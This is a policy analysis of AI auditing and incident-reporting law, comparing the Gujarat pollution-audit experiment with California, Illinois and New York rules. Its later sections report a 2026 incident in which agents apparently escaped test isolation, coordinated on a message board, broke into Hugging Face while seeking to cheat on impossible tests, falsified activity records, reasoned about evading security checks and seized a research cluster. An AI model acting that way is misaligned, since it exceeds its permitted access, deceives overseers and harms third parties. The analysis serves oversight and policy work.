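Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits in 2009 and 2010:

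- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

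The other factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's measurements from nearly the same time, under both systems.

The readings for particulates, the soot and dust in the smoke, showed the clearest sign of cheating. At factories that paid their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of the readings as over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' figures were also bunched suspiciously just below the limit.

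| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | In the auditors' reports | In the repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor and central payment | 39% | 14% |

A figure just below the limit is a convenient one to invent, since it passes the factory without looking too good to be true.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings at the factories with ordinary audits were false passes, in which the auditor reported a level within the limit when the true level was above it. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, but some misreporting continued, judging by the 39% in the table.

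Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more violations at the factories it had been assigned. Auditors who had been inventing readings for their clients took real ones when the terms of the job changed, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

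### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at all the factories they could. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping their readings shrinks the estimate by between a third and almost a half, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

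The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. So factories seem to have cut their pollution only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

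The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Central payment would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors would probably keep higher fees as profit if nobody repeated their readings.

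Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

The researchers said they knew of no audit market anywhere in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly, so the problem may extend beyond weak enforcement in one Indian state. They also cited a study of two American credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business to lose.

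### How far the lesson carries over to AI

The repeat readings worked because two teams with the same equipment should get roughly the same reading at the same pipe. Some work on AI can be checked in the same way. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or check the logs to see whether the company ran the test on the date it gave. SB 1047's requirement to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests would have made these checks easier.

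A judgment that a plan is adequate is much harder to re-check. Two honest experts might disagree about whether a danger threshold is too high, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Paying reviewers according to how well they agree with a second reviewer could then reward conventional opinions. For these judgments, it might be better to publish the reviewer's reasoning and let other experts criticize it.

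AI auditors also have very few potential clients. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, while only a few developers are large enough for the state AI laws to cover. A firm that specialises in auditing them may get most of its income from two or three clients, which would make it very reluctant to offend any of them. Randomly reassigning auditors every year would be wasteful if a new auditor needed months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated settings such as financial auditing.

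Auditors' concern for their reputations, the usual reason given for trusting them, does not always keep them honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. A bad AI audit could ruin a firm in the same way, and in a small market everybody would hear about it. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books. Reputation is also a weaker check on audits of catastrophic risk, because a careless auditor might approve weak precautions for ten years without anything going wrong.

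### What the state AI laws require

SB 53, California's current law, requires large developers to describe any use of third parties but does not require an audit. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill about AI auditors, describes the audit clause that the Legislature removed. Each year, an independent auditor with access to any reasonably necessary materials would have reported on whether the developer was complying with its own safety protocol, and the results would have gone to the attorney general.

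The committee found that California legislators had also removed audit clauses from bills on AI in health care and on companion chatbots. By July 2026, the state had enacted no requirement for an independent audit of an AI system.

New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require audits either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in New York or California. Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

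From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain their methods, and describe the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

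Lawyers differ on what the Illinois audits cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes them as examining "model risks and mitigations", while Latham & Watkins calls them compliance audits. The required contents of the audit report support Latham's narrower description, because an auditor could provide them all without testing a model or saying whether the company's thresholds were sensible. Illinois addresses outside testing separately, in the descriptive clause it copied from California.

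The words "substantially" and "material" also give a lenient auditor some discretion. In Gujarat, auditors who wanted to please a client reported a number just below the limit. An auditor of an AI developer could describe a serious lapse as immaterial without inventing anything. The auditor would have less discretion if the developer's framework contained precise commitments, because it is difficult to call 40 hours of testing substantially the same as 100.

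### Four versions of an audit rule

The table compares the Illinois audit with the one in SB 1047 and with two proposals from June 2026. One is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The other is Anthropic's proposal, which is part of a policy framework for advanced AI. The details of both proposals come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

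| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 | Twice a year | Regularly |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from federally licensed organisations | The developer, from qualified evaluators |
| Independence | State regulations on audits; penalties for auditors | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Federal rules on conflicts of interest | No financial interest in the developer or major conflicts |
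| What the reviewer examines | Compliance, including the duty of reasonable care | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance and whether the framework is adequate | The developer's risk report and its estimate of the risk |
| Access | Unredacted materials | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Unredacted risk report, most capable models, and answers to questions |
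| What the public sees | The auditor's report, with redactions | A high-level summary from the developer | Federal reports on the combined findings | The evaluator's own review |
| What can follow a bad finding | A lawsuit by the attorney general | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Referral to the US attorney general or another agency | Published criticism |

The developer chooses the reviewer in all four. Illinois's ban on financial interests evidently does not cover the audit fee, since the developer hires the auditor. Such a ban would stop an auditor from owning shares in the company but not from hoping for next year's contract.

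Anthropic comes closest to addressing this by suggesting that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. That resembles the central fund in Gujarat. But the developer would still select the evaluator, and the researchers who studied Gujarat thought central payment worked poorly if clients could choose their own reviewers. A state could fix this by assigning evaluators itself, perhaps for three years at a time, and having a second team repeat a sample of the work.

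SB 1047 had the strongest penalties for auditors. It would have prohibited them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. These penalties help against outright lies, but they do less about an auditor who asks few awkward questions, because it is hard to prove that someone deliberately avoided looking for problems.

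The public would also have learned more under SB 1047 than it will in Illinois. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, whereas Illinois requires them to publish only a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report. Companies have a strong incentive to make that summary favorable, although the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report and would notice a false summary if they read both.

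The evidence from Gujarat also suggests considering the consequences of an unfavorable report for the company. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A court case would also bring bad publicity, which might matter more. But if delaying a model for a month would cost far more than the fine, even an honest auditor might not change the company's decision.

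### The White House Accord

The six companies that joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They may have auditors before Illinois requires any. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They will have to choose those auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, a month later.

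The Accord could still be useful. Auditors who start in early 2027 would have a year to learn the work before the Illinois duty begins, and officials could see which methods found problems. But it is not illegal for a company to break a voluntary commitment.

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require developers to hire auditors, but in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may call themselves an auditor.

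SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has competent staff and is free from the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each designated organisation will report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

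SB 813 allows the organisation to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out paying extra for a favourable result, but it does not prevent the corruption found in Gujarat, where a factory could hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The successful experiment also used a flat fee, but factories in it could not choose their auditors.

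The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final version does not mention that ban. Without such a ban, an auditor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to go easy on it, even if they never discuss a job during the audit.

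Licensing mainly helps keep out incompetent auditors and gives the state a way to punish dishonest ones. Before the experiment, Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified, and could lose their certification, yet they filed many false reports. California's system may work better if officials investigate complaints energetically, but registration alone is weak evidence that an auditor will tell a client something unwelcome.

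The new organisations may also have no customers. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to engage one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The law gives companies a small incentive to get an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat the fact that the system was audited as relevant, though not conclusive. This could encourage companies to get audits, but also to look for easy ones.

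Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Technology companies' main objection is practical. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it had no standard procedures, no adequate rules for auditors' conduct, and too few resources for such complex work. They wanted auditors to have credentials, a duty of confidentiality, and legal responsibility for misconduct.

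The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from the letter that the obstacle was the lack of rules about who may do audits and how, not a lack of interest in them. This is a fair reply. Also, people rarely train for a profession that has no clients, so a state that waits for enough auditors before requiring audits may wait indefinitely. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives firms time to hire and learn.

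The lack of standards is a more serious problem for Illinois. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which has a settled meaning for company accounts but not for AI safety frameworks. Transparency Coalition describes a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. Two auditors in 2028 could use very different methods and both defend them as best practice, and a developer could hire the less demanding one.

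Opinion on mandatory outside testing has moved quickly. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require some kind of third-party testing eventually, but thought the right standards were not obvious and wanted to experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for qualified outsiders to test powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that did badly, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill.

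### Grading how much an audit proves

Grading audits is one way to cope with immature standards, because readers then know what a clean report means. The version of SB 813 that the committee considered in July 2026 had two grades. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered whether a system met state law. An "advanced safety standard" would have covered whether it went substantially further, including whether its safeguards were adequate and the remaining risk was appropriate for its purpose. A seven-member state commission would have written and updated both standards.

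The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that the higher grade would let careful developers show credibly that they had done more than the minimum. The grades would also have separated whether a company followed the rules from whether its system was safe, which is harder to determine.

The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet warned that developers would face conflicting definitions of best practice, because Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes. The Chamber's objection is weaker for frontier AI, where the commission could have concentrated on a few kinds of catastrophic risk. The Legislature dropped the commission and both grades before passing the bill.

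Grades would not have solved the problem of companies paying their own assessors. A company could have shopped for a lenient assessor just as easily at the higher grade as at the lower one, and would have had more to gain. But grades would have made it harder for a company to present a check of its paperwork as proof that its model was safe.

### Secrecy

Auditors can't do much without seeing information that companies have good reason to keep secret, such as their security measures and the results of biological tests. Each additional auditor gives attackers more people and computers to target, which is presumably why California's agency must consider lapses in an auditor's cybersecurity.

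Companies already share confidential information with their lawyers and accountants, who are bound by duties of confidentiality. Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, but would otherwise generally leave them free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. It would also have evaluators say publicly whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, so readers would have the opinion of someone who had seen the redacted passages.

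An auditor's freedom to complain about the review itself matters because a company can weaken an audit without pressing the auditor to change its conclusions. For example, it can hand over documents late or offer a model for testing two days before the deadline. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, so an official who reads the full report may spot such gaps, but the public will have only the company's summary.

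## Which incidents should put a plan to the test

An accident is a better test of a safety plan than an audit, because the company usually knows in advance when the auditor will arrive. If a school catches fire during lunch, the time it takes to get the pupils out is better evidence about its evacuation plan than a year of scheduled drills.

A law can use such events as *incident triggers*, defined events that oblige an organisation to report, investigate, stop or revise its plan. A company normally decides what outsiders hear about its safety work, and when. A trigger takes away some of that control, because the company must act once the event has happened, even if the timing is inconvenient. In a food plant, a small-scale trigger occurs whenever a batch misses its critical limit. For catastrophic risks, it is harder to choose an event that comes before the catastrophe but doesn't happen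 routinely.

### What California requires developers to report

SB 53 calls its trigger a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
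4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer of any size must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, which can be up to $1 million.

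Under the act, deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. Stealing a model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident, however valuable the model. The act's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition that also counts theft of weights that causes property damage or loss. The mismatch may be left over from an earlier draft. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

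A developer reporting an incident under SB 53 must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement", and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The law requires little after that. The office must review the report and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor or other agencies. The public cannot obtain it, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year. The developer may send a fuller report later, but SB 53 does not require it to do so, or to investigate the cause, pause its work or change its framework.

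Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by an AI model could tell the state without waiting for the developer to report it. But the office can choose whether to review such reports.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, as AEI notes in its comparison of the three states. A company working in all three will probably plan around the shortest deadline. But a shorter deadline makes no difference if an event falls outside the law's definition of an incident.

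### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to get a true measure of their abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The models got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents (models working on their own through many steps) had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had received impossible test problems and were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

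Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one tried to do so.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint California's attorney general later filed. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

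OpenAI had had earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it then makes repairs and resumes testing |
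| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents have gained control of one of its own research clusters |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and discloses its involvement |

The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others.

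The accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. The company wrote that its own alert led it to the connection and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The difference matters because SB 53's 15-day reporting period runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

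### Testing the July events against the four definitions

The clause on model weights does not apply because, even if agents had copied a model's weights while inside OpenAI's systems, nobody was hurt as a result.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the July events, which involved two of the dangers on SB 53's list, an unsupervised cyberattack and models evading their developer's control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could also cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Reading "harm" in the reporting clause to include small harms would be strained, since a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised if there are no casualties.

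The clause on loss of control does not apply because its last few words require death or injury, and the incident caused neither. The rest of the clause fits almost perfectly. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

If the agents had instead broken into a hospital's network and delayed one patient's treatment, causing lasting harm, that injury could have made the incident reportable, even though the models, the failed barriers and the missed warnings would have been the same. The duty to report would have depended on which organisation the agents happened to attack. A state that wants to know whether a developer can control its models learns almost as much from an attack that injures nobody.

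The clause on deceiving the developer does not require harm, and whether it applies here is arguable. There was certainly deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some falsified activity, though every example the researchers saw was a small test. Agents also frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

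OpenAI could reply that the agents weren't trying to deceive it. They falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. Such a scorer is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by people, and the clearest examples involved Hugging Face and other targets.

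However, SB 53 does not require the deception to be aimed at a human. A developer would also read transcripts to find out what its agents had done, so falsifying them could weaken its monitoring whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

The act excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of a practice target. If the act excluded every evaluation, a developer would not have to report a model that deceived it during a mathematics test.

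The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's description of the events as a "warning shot" suggests that it did, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and the falsification was limited. SB 53 does not explain how to measure the increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not reporting the events, even though the state could also reasonably have demanded a report.

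### How officials and the law's author responded

The state did not make that argument. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the public evidence about falsified records came out 16 days later, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The office may have had private information at the time of the hearing, but it took its position before outsiders could check the incident against the clause most likely to apply.

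A spokesperson for the office defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That describes the law fairly, and most such incidents presumably matter little to an emergency agency. But in this one, hundreds of agents attacked another company without human direction, which is close to what the Legislature meant by loss of control.

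Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained more broadly at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of incident reports wouldn't show whether they are, because it could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have read the definitions narrowly.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, became more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

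The text of SB 1047 supports him. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI could not have relied on the lack of injuries, though it could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk.

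### An outside investigation on the company's terms

Since the state had not required an inquiry, OpenAI decided what outsiders could investigate. It invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

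OpenAI was generous in several respects. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. Without this work, the public would know much less about how the agents cooperated or why they attacked.

But OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out what its staff had seen in May and the later takeover of its research cluster. The two sides also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, and the quality of the company's investigation and proposed remedies. Anyone checking whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan would have needed answers on those subjects.

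The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, because there were far too many for three people. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

The METR investigators also wrote that they knew a harsh investigation could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly when factories could neither choose nor pay them. The METR investigators were not paid, but they still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, and they or others will need a company's permission for the next investigation.

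A legal trigger could remove that dependence by giving officials the power to appoint investigators and set their questions. SB 53's trigger doesn't give them that power. Even if the July events had clearly qualified, OpenAI would have had to give the state only the short statement.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

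If the allegation is right, the public had heard about at most roughly a third of the incidents. But it is untested, and the two numbers may be counts of different things. One team might record a single incident where another records five, and some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial. The gap also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because SB 53's definitions would mostly have excluded incidents that harmed nobody.

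The allegation does suggest how little the existing trigger reveals. The state apparently obtained the larger number because a spectacular attack prompted an investigation, and it might never have asked otherwise. Other developers could have similar records that no official has requested. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that their competitors' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures.

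### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

SB 53's definition of an incident already covers unreleased models, at least in principle, and the state's report form must include a question about internal use. OpenAI's more important change is the duty to monitor. Under the present law, a developer has to report only what it discovers, so a company that doesn't watch its models during training will have little to report, and better monitoring can only add to its reporting duties.

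The proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), it covers only conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" is valuable because the company would not have to wait for damage. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, but an agent that took over OpenAI's own computers might not, because no third party would be involved. Yet a developer's loss of control over its own systems may be more alarming.

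OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for its request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, head of a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the added costs could protect established developers from smaller ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary. The Legislature could reduce the burden on smaller developers by applying the monitoring duty only to large ones, as it did with frameworks.

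### What a chemical release sets in motion

US rules on chemical accidents require a plant to investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one, even if no one was hurt. This requirement appears in the rules of both the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates worker safety at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and the EPA, which regulates the danger to people and places outside.

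Suppose a valve sticks at a plant that stores chlorine, and an operator closes a second valve by hand just in time. No chlorine escapes, but a large cloud easily could have. The plant must begin an investigation within 48 hours, record what contributed to the incident, deal with the recommendations, and keep the report for five years. An inspector can ask to see the report, but the plant doesn't have to send it to the federal government.

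If chlorine does escape and injures someone or forces neighbours to evacuate, the plant must also update the risk management plan it files with the EPA. It has six months to add the accident to the plan's accident history, along with the date by which it expects to make any changes the investigation recommended. The next inspector can then check whether the plant made those changes.

The outside audit is the least secure part of the system. In 2017 the EPA decided to require plants to have one after a serious accident, but the first Trump administration repealed the requirement before plants had to comply. The Biden administration restored it in 2024, with compliance due in May 2027. In March 2025 the EPA, again under Trump, said it would reconsider the 2024 rule. In 2026 plants still have to investigate near misses and update their plans after accidents, but the 2024 rule does not yet require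 any of them to hire an outside auditor, and it may never do so.

A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI in late May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The company would have had to investigate at once and write down the cause. That might have alerted the people who handled the July outage to the message board, though they might still have misjudged its importance.

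Near misses are harder to define for AI than for chlorine leaks. Engineers can calculate how far the gas would have spread if a second valve had also failed, but nobody can make a comparable calculation of how close a group of AI agents came to causing a disaster. A company could therefore often claim that nothing catastrophic could "reasonably" have followed.

### Where to set the threshold

The table applies four possible triggers to three of the 2026 events and to a hypothetical theft. The entries are judgments, since no court has ruled on any of them.

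| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | OpenAI's proposed definition | A near-miss rule like the chemical one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission, late May | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable | Probably |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable, because of the deception | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | Arguable, if they used deception | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
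| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably |

If a low threshold had required OpenAI to report the late-May event within 15 days, the state would have known about it by about mid-June, nearly a month before the attack. Under SB 53's high threshold, a company that reports everything the law requires may still give its first warning after someone has died.

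A low threshold could also bring officials so many reports that they miss the one that matters. Models often try small forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. If developers had to report every attempt, officials could receive thousands of reports. Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant in Virginia wrote 69 violation records in a year, and nobody acted on the pattern. An agency that has just begun to hire AI specialists would probably do no better with more reports.

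Low thresholds can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer with thorough monitoring will find more incidents than a careless competitor, and its longer list may make it seem more dangerous. SB 53 reduces this problem by keeping incident reports out of public records, but it does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would help more, because a company could no longer keep its list short by not looking for incidents.

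However, a high reporting threshold discourages companies from disclosing near misses, because it leaves that disclosure voluntary. A company that publishes its near misses attracts lawsuits and bad headlines while its competitors say nothing. If every developer had to report the same events, reporting them would do a company less harm.

Different duties could have different thresholds. METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Similarly, under the chemical rules, a near miss leads to an internal investigation, and an accident with injuries leads to a change in the plan on file. California could require developers to log minor incidents, report those in which an agent gets past a security barrier, and accept an outside investigation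 when an agent enters another organisation's systems. Officials could inspect the log when they had reason to, much as Bonta seems to have done with his subpoena, but without needing a disaster first.

Someone would still have to sort the reports. In their November report for Carnegie, Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information among the choices California must make early. They also say the state needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

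The wording of a trigger matters as much as its severity threshold. An engineer can tell within minutes whether a model under test has reached the internet without permission, but lawyers could spend weeks deciding whether its behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company has an incentive to let them conclude that it does not. A trigger based on a readily observable event would be easier to apply under a 72-hour deadline, and an investigator could later check the logs to see when the company knew.

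A law that sets a short reporting deadline also needs to require follow-up reports. Fifteen days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it was still investigating, and the outside researchers had barely started. A report filed then could not have contained most of what the public learned on 26 August. SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to report what it learns later.

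## Who can enforce a plan, and how freely a company can rewrite it

An audit or incident report may show that a company broke its plan, but someone with legal power then has to enforce the plan. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a fine. The company can also change the plan whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

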